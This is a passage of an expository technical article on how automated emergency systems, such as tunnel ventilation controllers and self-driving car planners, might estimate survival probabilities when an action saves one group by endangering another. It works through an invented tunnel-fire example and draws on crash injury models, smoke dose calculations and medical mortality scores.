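# Estimating survival probabilities when an automated emergency decision saves one group by endangering another

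## The decision and the probabilities it needs

Automated emergency systems detect a hazard, such as a fire or an oncoming vehicle, and respond within seconds or minutes, often before anyone nearby understands what is happening. Usually the response helps everyone nearby. In some emergencies, however, every available response improves one group's chances of survival and worsens another's. For example, when a vehicle burns in the middle of a road tunnel with people on both sides, fans that keep smoke away from one side push it over the other. To choose a response, the system needs an estimate of each person's probability of survival under each option, and a rule for turning those estimates into a decision.

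The system chooses from at least two actions, one of which may be to do nothing, and its choice affects at least two groups of people. Each person has a survival probability under each action, which is the estimated chance that the person lives if the system takes that action. Switching from one action to another raises survival probabilities in one group and lowers them in another, so no action is best for everyone.

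### Rationing and endangering

Emergency services are much more familiar with a different hard choice, rationing, in which one group goes without help but the decision lowers nobody's chances of survival. A dispatcher with one ambulance and two crash sites must leave somebody waiting. The injuries of the people who wait may well get worse, but they would have got worse in the same way without an ambulance. In the tunnel, the system starts fans that send smoke to people who were breathing fairly clean air.

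To distinguish rationing from endangering people, we can compare each person's survival probability under the proposed action with their probability under the default, which is what happens if the system does nothing. Rationing lowers nobody's probability below the default, while an action that does so endangers the person affected. The comparison does not assume any answer to whether endangering people is morally worse than failing to save them.

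### A tunnel fire with 16 people

Many road tunnels have fans that push air along the tube towards one exit. When traffic flows freely in one direction, drivers ahead of the fire leave, and the fans can blow the smoke over the empty road behind them. Two-way traffic or a traffic jam leaves people on both sides of the fire, and Bettelini and Bettelini (2021), in *Towards Optimum Control and Operation of Tunnel Ventilation Systems*, describe the resulting conflict as fundamental. At air speeds of up to two or three metres per second, smoke tends to travel along the top of the tunnel, with clearer air underneath. Fans strong enough to stop the smoke from spreading upstream (the side the air comes from) usually break up that layer, leaving people downstream with smoke at head height.

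People caught in a road tunnel fire have to get themselves out within the first few minutes, so there is little time to decide what to do with the fans. Bettelini and Bettelini recommend fully automatic control for that phase, because operators under stress make mistakes. They add that leaving the fans off in case of doubt is sometimes an excellent option, for instance in a tunnel with little slope. In a 2015 fire in Norway, the fans started automatically and sent smoke through the part of the tunnel that held the most road users, according to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on coach fire in the Gudvanga tunnel* (2016).

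A fictional fire illustrates the arithmetic. Ten people are upstream of a burning vehicle and six are downstream. The fans are off, and the system can start them or leave them off. The probabilities are also invented, with values that give the two actions similar results.

| Group | People | Survival probability, fans off | Survival probability, fans on | Change in expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
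| Upstream | 10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | +2.0 |
| Downstream | 6 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −1.8 |
| Both | 16 | | | +0.2 |

The example leaves out the intermediate settings available to real operators. One common compromise is a gentle airflow of 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second, which Bettelini and Bettelini call "never entirely satisfactory".

The expected survivors of an action are the sum of the survival probabilities of everyone it affects. If E(a) stands for the expected survivors under action a, and p₁(a) for the first person's survival probability under that action, then

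E(a) = p₁(a) + p₂(a) + … + p₁₆(a)

With the fans off, the expected number of survivors is 10 × 0.70 + 6 × 0.90 = 7.0 + 5.4 = 12.4. With the fans on, it is 10 × 0.90 + 6 × 0.60 = 9.0 + 3.6 = 12.6. Adding these terms is valid even when people's fates depend on one another, as they do when everyone breathes the same smoke.

The net difference is the expected survivors if the system acts minus the expected survivors under the default. Here it is 12.6 − 12.4 = 0.2. Across 100 identical fires, starting the fans would save about 200 more people upstream and cause about 180 more deaths downstream, for a net gain of about 20 lives. The difference is small because two large quantities nearly cancel, so a modest error in either one can be larger than the difference itself.

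Expected survivors are a special case of a more general formula used in research on self-driving cars. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) considers an automated car on a two-lane bridge when a bus swerves into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which works only if the bus corrects its course. For each path, the software would list the possible outcomes, multiply each outcome's severity by its probability given that path, and add up the products to find the safest path. If severity means the number of deaths, the sum is the expected number of deaths. In the tunnel, expected deaths are 3.6 with the fans off and 3.4 with them on, so minimising expected deaths and maximising expected survivors lead to the same choice.

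Goodall regards the list of choices, outcomes and probabilities as the most technically complex part of the formula, and severity as the most morally difficult. Counting survivors settles the severity question by treating every death as equal and ignoring injuries. He also expects the software to estimate the confidence in its probabilities, partly from the quality of the sensor data. Neither his formula nor the sum of expected survivors includes that confidence, so a probability of 0.60 gives 3.6 expected survivors downstream whether it comes from a thorough model or a guess.

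### Default, margin and pause

The default depends on whether the fans are already running when the fire starts. If they are, perhaps to clear exhaust fumes, doing nothing leaves them on. Switching them off would then lower the upstream group's survival probability from 0.90 to 0.70 and raise the downstream group's from 0.60 to 0.90, for a net difference of −0.2. The people and the four probabilities are the same as before, but acting would now endanger the upstream group.

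Medical statisticians use "default" in another sense. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines the default decision as the one a person would take without any predictive information. If a tunnel operator's policy is always to start the fans, starting them is the default decision in this sense, even though the fans are off when the alarm sounds.

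A designer may not want the system to endanger six people for a net gain of 0.2 expected survivors. The margin quantifies this reluctance as the factor by which the expected gain to one group must exceed the expected loss to the other before the system may act. In the tunnel, the ratio of gain to loss is 2.0 / 1.8, or about 1.11. The system therefore starts the fans if the margin is 1 but leaves them off if it is 1.5, which would require an expected gain of at least 2.7 upstream.

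The right margin depends on how much weight a loss carries against a gain, which data on fires cannot determine. The margin is similar to the threshold in medicine at which a predicted risk leads to treatment, and Van Calster and colleagues insist that medical rather than statistical arguments should set that threshold. Their example is surgery for ovarian tumours, where a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each operation on a malignant tumour. When researchers asked clinicians in several countries, the thresholds ranged from 5% (up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (up to three for every two). The comparison is imperfect because each patient stands to gain or lose from her own operation, while in the tunnel the gain and the loss fall on different people. Somebody also has to choose the margin before the emergency. Goodall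 points out that a human driver can decide how to crash in the moment, but an automated vehicle follows logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier.

Besides acting or leaving things alone, the system can pause for a limited time to gather information or ask a person, while the default continues. But in the tunnel, the fans stay off during the pause and the smoke keeps spreading, so the upstream group's survival probability may have fallen below 0.70 by the time an answer arrives.

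### Calibration, discrimination and counterfactual estimates

A prediction model can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of survival will survive. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people who die above people who survive in predicted risk. It is usually measured by taking pairs of people, one who died and one who survived, and calculating the proportion of pairs in which the person who died had the higher predicted risk. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

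Van Calster and colleagues report a ranking score of 0.91 for a model that predicts malignancy, tested on 894 women with ovarian tumours. They note that dividing all of the model's probabilities by 100 would leave this score unchanged, but a doctor who followed the new figures would advise against major surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk.

The expected number of survivors is a sum of probabilities, so it depends on calibration, and a good ranking cannot make up for bad calibration. Suppose the tunnel system estimates the downstream risk of death at half its true value under both actions, at 0.05 instead of 0.10 with the fans off and 0.20 instead of 0.40 with them on. The two groups keep their order under either action, so discrimination is unchanged. But the expected loss downstream shrinks from 1.8 to 0.9 and the net difference grows from 0.2 to 1.1, which makes a near tie look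 like a clear case for turning the fans on.

Only one of the two actions can happen in a given fire, so comparing fans on with fans off requires a counterfactual estimate, which is an estimate of what would happen under the action the system does not take. Calibration in the ordinary sense does not address this difficulty. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard clinical prediction models are not built for such estimates. They estimate the risk of people with certain characteristics, not what the risk would become if a doctor changed the treatment. In models of heart disease, for example, blood-pressure drugs commonly come out with the wrong sign, as though they raised the risk. A likely reason is that doctors prescribe them to people already in greater danger.

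Tunnel records could mislead in the same way. If operators start the fans mainly in the worst fires, more people will have died with the fans on, and a model fitted to those records will predict that fans increase deaths even where they save lives. As one remedy, Sperrin and colleagues discuss fixing the treatment effect at a value from another source, such as a set of randomised trials. This works only if the effect carries over to the new population and no unmeasured factor distorts it. Randomised trials cannot provide that value for tunnel fires, because they would require putting people in burning tunnels.

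### Chance and error

Even with perfect probabilities, the outcome of a single fire would be uncertain. If each person's fate were independent of the others', the number of survivors would typically differ from its expected value by about 1.6 with the fans off and about 1.5 with the fans on. A difference of 0.2 survivors is too small to detect against that variation, so one fire provides almost no evidence about whether the system chose well. This variation is due to chance, which is distinct from error, the gap between the estimated probability and the true one.

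Statisticians call uncertainty due to chance aleatoric and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes the example of a forecaster who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, while on another day her best estimate of 20% may be unreliable because she has little data. The distinction depends on the model, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that counts as irreducible within a chosen modelling framework. For example, a system without cameras treats whether a person downstream can walk as a matter of chance, but it could find out if it had cameras.

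Chance partly averages out over a group, and so do errors that are independent from person to person. If the system misjudged each of the six downstream survival probabilities by 0.05, independently and with equal chances of being too high or too low, the errors would typically add up to about 0.12 of a survivor. An error that affects everyone in a group in the same direction does not average out. If the smoke is more toxic than the model assumes and the true survival probability downstream is 0.55 for all six, expected survivors with the fans on fall by 0.3 to 12.3, which makes turning on the fans the worse choice.

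*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* suggests that the distinction between chance (aleatoric uncertainty) and lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) might not matter to a system that has to choose immediately. The distinction does not change the expected number of survivors. Suppose the downstream survival probability with the fans on is either 0.50 or 0.70, and the two values are equally likely. The average is 0.60, so the expected number of downstream survivors is still 3.6 and the net difference is still 0.2. The distinction matters a great deal if the system can pause, because a pause can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not chance. If the system learns that the value is 0.50, the net difference becomes −0.4 and the fans should stay off. If the value is 0.70, the net difference is +0.8.

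More data does not reduce every error. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple example. A hidden coin has landed heads or tails. All the available records come from one setting, where outcomes are random and unrelated to the coin, but the prediction concerns a second setting, where the outcome matches the coin. A million more records from the first setting would leave the prediction just as uncertain, while a single observation from the second would remove the uncertainty completely. In a noisy variant where one record in a thousand comes from the second setting, 500 records still leave, on average, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty.

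The proof shows that such errors can exist, but not how common they are in tunnels. One might arise, for example, when it is unclear whether the six people downstream can reach an exit. Another thirty seconds of readings from the smoke detectors beside the fire will probably not help, but one look through a camera might.

The designer of such a system has three questions to answer. Can anyone estimate the survival probabilities under both actions from what a system can measure in the first minutes of an emergency? How far can the designer trust those estimates, given what has happened to people in past emergencies? And when the net difference is as small as 0.2, should the system act, keep to the default, or pause?

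## Models that turn conditions into survival probabilities

The survival probabilities in the tunnel example are invented. A real system would have to calculate them by locating and counting the people, predicting the hazard each person would face under each action, converting that exposure into a probability of death, and adding up the results for each group. Research on self-driving cars is most useful for predicting the hazard, fire engineering for converting exposure into harm, and medicine for estimating the chance that an injured person dies. Launch-safety analysts follow similar steps for falling rocket debris.

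### Locating and counting people

A self-driving car detects other road users with cameras, radar and laser scanners many times a second, and the results are already probabilities. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives an example in which the software has 90% confidence that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, puts the chance that she will run into the road at 70%, and is 98% certain that the blind spot is clear. If the 70% applies only when she is there, the chance of a person in the road is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, compared with a 2% chance that the next lane is occupied.

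A car's external sensors give little indication of how many people are in other vehicles. Wu (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Cost-Prediction-Based Decision-Making Framework For Unavoidable Collisions Using Ethical Foundations*, avoids this problem by assuming that vehicles exchange information about their occupants by radio. A tunnel operator may have cameras and a count of the vehicles that have entered, but smoke can block the cameras, and the count does not show how many people are in each vehicle.

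The number of people in each group matters as much as their survival probabilities. With seven people downstream instead of six, the expected loss there rises from 1.8 to 2.1 lives while the expected gain upstream stays at 2.0, so the net gain falls from +0.2 to −0.1. Missing one passenger is enough to reverse the choice. If the system cannot determine the number of people, it can use the expected number in each group, as long as a person's chance of survival does not depend on how many others are there. Crowding at an emergency exit would violate that condition.

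### Expected severity

In symbols, Goodall's formula for the car on the bridge is

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X)

Here X is a path the car could take, x is a possible outcome of that path, s(x) is the outcome's severity and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes the path. Suppose that driving off the bridge has a severity of 0.8, hitting the bus head-on 0.5, and trying to squeeze past 0 if it succeeds and 0.8 if it fails. If the bus has a 10% chance of returning to its own lane in time, trying to squeeze past has an expected severity of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the head-on crash is the best option. Trying to squeeze past becomes the best option only if that chance is above 37.5%. In this case, the software therefore only needs an estimate accurate enough to tell whether the chance is above or below 37.5%.

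A Google patent from 2015, which Goodall discusses, applies the same multiplication to a much smaller decision. A self-driving car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give it a better view, at a small risk of a crash. The patent lists what could go wrong:

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
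| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses information from its camera's current position | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| The car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

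The four kinds of crash have a combined penalty of 6.5, so a spoiled right turn counts for more than seven times as much as all of them. Goodall cautions that the magnitudes are only examples and may not resemble anything in use. Still, the table shows how much the result depends on the scale used to compare crashes, lost information and missed turns. Counting expected survivors avoids the need for such a scale, but it requires a probability of death for each kind of crash, which the table lacks.

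The crash probabilities are also hard to check. They range from one in 100,000 to three in 10,000, so a single car would have to make the manoeuvre many thousands of times to test them. Goodall says that such probabilities often come from past experience, data or models, and in some cases from educated guesses.

### A planner that calculates each road user's risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) implements the idea in working software. At each time step, the planner generates many candidate paths for the car and calculates the risk each path poses to every road user.

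The calculation begins with a neural network that predicts where the other road users will go. For each future moment it gives a bell-shaped probability distribution of positions around the most likely path. From this distribution and the shapes of the vehicles, the planner calculates the probability p that the car and the other road user collide at that moment. It then multiplies p by H, the estimated harm if they do, and takes the largest product over the planning period:

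risk = maximum over time of (p × H)

Suppose a car passes a cyclist and the collision probabilities at three successive moments are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, with a harm of 0.5 throughout. The planner uses the highest probability, so its risk is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. It does not add the probabilities because they are not independent: predictions that put the cyclist in the car's way at one moment will often put her there a fraction of a second later too. The chance of a collision at any of the three moments could range from 0.05, if the dangerous predictions overlap completely, to 0.10, if they do not overlap at all. The planner therefore uses the lowest possible value. This matters little if it understates every path's risk by the same factor, but if it halves one path's risk and leaves another's unchanged, the planner can rank the two paths in the wrong order.

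The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk, and it considers paths above that limit only if there are none below it. For the remaining paths, it weighs the average risk to all road users against how unequally they share the risk, the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and each road user's responsibility for the danger. It also considers speed and comfort, unless every path is above the limit. Only the average risk resembles a count of expected survivors, so the planner can choose a path with a higher total risk because it spreads the risk more evenly.

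### From a collision to an injury

Harm in this planner is a number from 0 to 1 that Geisslinger and colleagues matched to the probability of serious injury, not the probability of death. "Serious" means at least level 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (beyond treatment). The researchers used a US government sample of crash reports to fit separate curves for people inside vehicles and for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists.

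The main input is the sudden change in velocity that each party undergoes, written Δv. For road user A in a collision with road user B,

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other, and the fraction in front gives the lighter party the larger share of the change. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, then converts Δv into harm:

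H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The coefficients c₀ and c₁ set the position and steepness of the curve, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. This example uses the invented values c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.1 per km/h and c_area = 0. If two cars of equal mass collide head-on, both travelling at 50 km/h, each has a Δv of 50 km/h, so the probability of serious injury is H = 1 / (1 + e⁰) = 0.50 for the people in both. If both travel at 25 km/h, H falls to 0.08. If one car weighs 1,000 kg and the other 3,000 kg, and both travel at 50 km/h, the light car has a Δv of 75 km/h and an H of 0.92, while the heavy car has a Δv of 25 km/h and an H of 0.08.

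To estimate the probability of death from the probability of serious injury, the system would need to know what share of seriously injured people die, which varies by type of crash. Suppose one path carries a 0.50 probability of serious injury, after which 10% die, and another carries a probability of 0.30, after which 30% die. The probability of death is then 0.05 on the first path and 0.09 on the second. A planner that minimises serious injuries would choose the second path, even though the first offers a better chance of survival. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately stopped at serious injury because they did not want the software to judge whether death is worse than an injury that limits a person for life.

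Many injury models combine death with serious injury or concentrate on milder outcomes. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) estimates a single probability of severe or fatal injury when the front of one vehicle hits the side of another. It counts an injury as severe if the person needs inpatient treatment, so the estimate can include short hospital stays as well as deaths. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of crashes involving automated vehicles, warns against treating severity as one continuous scale. In its model, a stopped or parked vehicle was associated with no injury, while driving straight or turning became more relevant at the boundary with minor injury. A factor that separates minor injury from no injury may therefore be little help in predicting who dies.

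Deaths are also rare in crash records, so it is easy to overrate a model. Wu trained models on Canadian crash records from 1999 to 2017 to predict an injury level for each person rather than for each crash. Wu points out that high accuracy may only mean that a model puts everyone in the most common category. If one person in 100 dies, a model that predicts no deaths is right 99% of the time.

The chance of surviving a crash depends on who is in it as well as how hard they hit. Goodall cites research in which a 70-year-old was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk passenger twice as likely as a sober one. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age and sex, as ethics committees recommend. The resulting curve can be right on average but wrong for a particular group. For a coach full of pensioners, it underestimates the danger to all of them, so the errors don't cancel out.

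### Later planners and their simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to the car's occupants, and with a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each type of road user, pedestrians and cyclists faced much less risk with the new planner than with the selfish one, while the car's occupants faced only slightly more. In the accidents that occurred in the simulations, however, the two planners caused similar amounts of harm to people outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

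Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, gave the planner a different prediction network and more weight on total risk, then ran 2,000 scenarios. Total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, and the share of scenarios that the car completed rose from 70.70% to 77.95%. But harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users rose about 11%, from 3.11 to 3.45. Wei and Wang suspect that the extra weight on total risk caused this increase, although the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the new network.

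*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) still uses the original method for calculating risk. It trains a driving system by trial and error, but it uses the same form of logistic curve and takes the maximum risk over the planning period.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, concentrated on computing speed and vehicle geometry. They cover each vehicle with overlapping circles, so that the severity of a crash can depend on which parts collide. One estimate takes about 0.26 milliseconds on a laptop with two circles per vehicle and 0.43 milliseconds with three. Set-up takes several seconds at most, and the car can complete it before driving off. But checking 100 paths at 20 moments for five road users requires 10,000 estimates, which take about 2.6 seconds with two circles per vehicle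 if the computer does them one after another.

Their severity measure is kinetic energy multiplied by weights that the designer chooses. In the demonstration, the weights ranged from 1 to 20, and the highest risk in a head-on crash was about 330,000. Such a figure can rank two paths for the same car, but estimating the number of survivors from it requires an injury curve.

In a companion study, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that earlier planners, including that of Geisslinger and colleagues, estimate risk only from the automated car's point of view. A cyclist suffers more in a collision with a car than the car's occupants do, and a driver with the automated car in her blind spot knows less about its next move than its software knows about hers. The new planner estimates the risk of each possible collision from both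 points of view. Across 683 scenarios, giving both sides equal weight exposed the car to 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than giving weight only to its own side, while the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. Giving weight only to the other road users worked worst overall, because it put the car in considerable danger without making the others consistently much safer.

Hardly any models yet describe how well other drivers can predict an automated car, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set that uncertainty by hand at three levels in their study. They also found that WaleNet (Watch-and-Learn-Net), a network trained to predict movements in this collection of scenarios, often gave physically impossible forecasts and was overconfident, particularly about the first moments. Whenever a forecast exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with one in which the vehicle keeps its speed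 and rate of turn. Geisslinger and colleagues used the same network for their collision probabilities, so the weakness may affect their results too. An overconfident forecast makes the distribution of positions too narrow, so the estimated probability of a collision is too low away from the predicted path and too high on it.

In the simulations by Geisslinger and colleagues and by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the other road users follow fixed paths and do not react to the car, although a real cyclist might brake or swerve. Simulations also provide no data on real injuries. When the harm in a simulated crash is calculated from the planner's own injury curve, a mistake in that curve distorts both the choice of path and the path's score. The experiments can show that a planner shifts calculated risk from cyclists to the car, but not that fewer cyclists would die.

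### Smoke and heat as a dose

Smoke harms people over minutes, so fire engineers add up the exposure rather than use its highest value, which suits a collision because the damage is instantaneous. For a toxic gas, they multiply the concentration by the time a person breathes it or, if the concentration changes, take the area under the curve of concentration against time. The international standards body ISO (1996) expresses this dose in parts per million times minutes. Dividing it by the dose that produces a given effect gives the fractional effective dose.

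The meaning of a fractional effective dose of 1 depends on the effect being measured. In the 1996 standard, which concerns lethal smoke, a dose of 1 kills half of a group of test animals. Calculations of escape from fires are usually based on incapacitation, the point at which people can no longer save themselves. For carbon monoxide, the incapacitating dose is commonly set at 35,000 parts per million times minutes.

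Suppose a person downstream of the tunnel fire is 240 metres from an exit. With the fans on, the smoke slows her to 0.5 metres per second, so she needs eight minutes to get out. She breathes 2,400 parts per million of carbon monoxide for the first three minutes and 4,000 for the other five. Her exposure is 2,400 × 3 + 4,000 × 5 = 27,200, and her fractional effective dose is 27,200 / 35,000 = 0.78. If she could walk at 1 metre per second, she would be out after four minutes with a dose of 0.32.

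Smoke can also contain hydrogen cyanide, and a full calculation adds its dose to that of carbon monoxide. According to *Tenability*, a handbook chapter on tunnel fires, researchers long regarded carbon monoxide as the only important poison because it is easy to measure in blood and forensic laboratories tested for it routinely. Carbon dioxide makes people breathe faster and so inhale more of the other gases. Rios, Arnalich and La Mendola (2018) include this effect in a tunnel simulation with a multiplier of e^(C/5), where C is the percentage of carbon dioxide in the air. At 3% the multiplier is 1.8, which would raise the woman's dose from 0.78 to 1.4.

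Heat works in a similar way. A guide to road-tunnel fires from National Academies Press explains that each minute in hot air adds a dose equal to one divided by the number of minutes that air would take to incapacitate a person. If the air would incapacitate them in ten minutes, each minute adds 0.1. Firefighters in protective clothing can normally stand radiant heat of 5 kilowatts per square metre for at least seven minutes, but for a stay of 20 minutes the level must not exceed 2 kilowatts per square metre. People in ordinary clothes would tolerate less.

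Standards for escape use these doses to calculate a time rather than a probability. ISO's *Life-threatening components of fire* (2007) estimates when people can no longer take effective action to escape because of toxic gas, heat or poor visibility. The next edition (ISO, 2012) calculates a separate time for each danger and treats the earliest as the most important. A tunnel designer can then check that everyone would be out before that time. To compare two fan settings when some people will not get out in time, the system also needs the proportion of people who collapse at a given dose.

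People differ in how much smoke they can tolerate. A common assumption is that the incapacitating doses in a population follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the dose has a bell-shaped curve. With a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on the scale of natural logarithms, the probability of incapacitation is

P = Φ(ln D)

where D is the fractional effective dose and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A dose of 1 then incapacitates half of the people exposed to it, and a dose of 0.3 about 11%. If everyone who collapses dies, the following doses reproduce the survival probabilities in the tunnel example:

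| Group | Fans | Fractional effective dose | Probability of incapacitation | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Off | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Upstream | On | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Downstream | Off | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Downstream | On | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The curve is steep enough that modest changes in the inputs can change the result substantially. If the model leaves out the effect of 3% carbon dioxide on breathing, it gives the downstream group a survival probability of 0.60 with the fans on, when the true value is about 0.36. Walking at 1 metre per second instead of 0.5 would raise the probability to 0.87.

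The dose thresholds are also uncertain. *Appendix 1 comparison between the ISO standard SFPE Handbook and AEGL*, from the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV), states that the formulas in a standard fire engineering handbook are based partly on human data and partly on animal experiments. It also separates impaired escape, incapacitation and death. Its preferred term for incapacitation is "life-threatening", because people in that state can no longer save themselves.

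### Forecasting the smoke in time to act

A dose calculation requires the concentration of each gas wherever people are, for as long as they are there, under both fan settings. Engineers can calculate these concentrations with computational fluid dynamics, which divides the tunnel into small cells and calculates how air, heat and smoke move between them. Rios and colleagues used this method to model a 440-metre section of tunnel. They recorded temperature, oxygen, carbon monoxide, visibility and dose every 10 metres along the tunnel and every 0.4 metres in height, and assumed that people normally walk at 1 metre per second but slow down in poor visibility. The model had between 2 and 16 million cells and needed a high-performance computer to finish in a reasonable time. The method is therefore practical for a study carried out before a tunnel opens, but too slow for a decision due within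 the first few minutes of a fire.

Machine learning lets engineers do most of the computing before a fire starts. They simulate many fires with different positions, sizes and airflows, and train a neural network to predict the simulated smoke from the readings the tunnel's sensors would have given. The trained network can then produce a forecast in seconds or less. *FireWorldBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand the physics of fire, lists uses of machine learning in fire safety that include locating the source, predicting smoke movement, estimating temperatures and helping to control ventilation. It mentions a tunnel-fire system called PolyUFire and another that locates fires in extra-wide immersed tunnels.

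According to *FireWorldBench*, most of this research aims at accuracy in a specific task, such as classifying a fire, locating it or forecasting sensor readings. The benchmark also tests whether a model can work out how an intervention would change the fire, which the fan decision depends on. A network trained only on fires with the fans running may forecast the next minute well but be useless for predicting what happens if they stay off. Simulated training data can cover both settings, which data from real fires seldom do. But the network will learn any errors in the simulations, such as a wrong estimate of how much carbon monoxide a burning lorry gives off, which temperature readings alone cannot correct.

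### Mortality scores in medicine

Injury curves and smoke doses both stop short of death. Medicine has models for the remaining step. One of the best known is the Trauma and Injury Severity Score, which estimates the probability that an injured patient survives. For blunt injuries, such as those from a car crash, a widely used version is

b = −0.4499 + 0.8085 R − 0.0835 I − 1.7430 A

survival probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−b))

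R summarises the patient's consciousness, blood pressure and breathing rate on a scale from 0 (worst) to about 7.84 (best). I describes the injuries. It is the sum of the squared Abbreviated Injury Scale grades for the worst injury in each of the three most badly injured parts of the body. A is 1 for patients aged 55 or over and 0 for younger adults.

For example, a partly conscious patient might have a score of 10 out of 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a systolic blood pressure of 80 and 32 breaths per minute. These values give R = 5.88. A grade 4 injury in one part of the body and a grade 3 injury in another give I = 16 + 9 = 25. For a 40-year-old, b is 2.22 and the survival probability is 0.90. For a 60-year-old with the same measurements, the probability is 0.62.

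Researchers can check such a score against real outcomes because hospitals record which patients survive. The score is much less useful to an automated system during an emergency. A paramedic can measure consciousness, blood pressure and breathing within minutes, but grading the injuries may take scans or surgery. The survival estimate also assumes that the patient has reached a hospital. A tunnel system that had to predict injuries before they happen would be using one model's predictions as input to another.

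Survival models account for time by using a hazard rate, which is the risk of dying in the next moment for someone who is still alive. If the rate is a constant h, the probability of being alive after time t is e^(−ht). Suppose people who have collapsed in the smoke face a hazard rate of 0.05 per minute. After 15 minutes, the fraction still alive is e^(−0.75) = 0.47, so firefighters arriving then could save nearly half.

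### Adding up each group

The last step takes a computer almost no time, but it combines every error made before it. The tunnel figures so far assume that everyone who collapses dies. If firefighters can reach the upstream side in time to save half of the people who collapse there, but cannot reach the downstream side, the upstream survival probability becomes 0.85 with the fans off and 0.95 with them on. Starting the fans then gains 10 × 0.10 = 1.0 expected survivors upstream and still loses 1.8 downstream, a net loss of 0.8, so the rescue makes it better to leave the fans off even though the smoke and the doses are unchanged.

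Errors that affect both actions alike do much less harm than errors confined to one. If all four doses in the tunnel are 20% higher than the model estimates, expected survivors fall to about 11.5 with the fans off and 11.8 with them on. Each total is off by nearly one person, but the net difference only moves from 0.2 to about 0.3. If only the downstream dose with the fans on is 20% higher than estimated, the net difference becomes −0.2. An error of about 9% in that dose is enough to bring the difference to zero.

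## Studies comparing predicted with observed survival

The most extensive evidence on the accuracy of survival predictions comes from intensive care, where hospitals treat thousands of critically ill people and record who dies. Fatal tunnel fires are far too rare to test predictions on that scale. The errors in medical scores are therefore the best available guide to how large a tunnel system's errors might be, although the people and the dangers are different.

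### Errors by age

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states had plans for allocating life support if it ran short. Most of the plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 and adds the grades. The score was originally designed to monitor intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, rather than to forecast who would die.

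Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, compared the score's predictions with the outcomes of 7,660 patients on life support at 22 hospitals in the American Midwest between March 2020 and March 2022. They chose a sample in which 90% had COVID-19, to resemble patients in a severe surge. None of the hospitals ran out of ventilators, so the records show how patients fared when they received life support. The researchers fitted their models to 12 hospitals in the Chicago area and tested them on ten in and around St Louis. Deaths, which included transfers to hospice care, were less common in the St Louis group (14% of periods on life support, against 23% in the Chicago group), so the researchers recalibrated the models to the lower overall rate before testing them.

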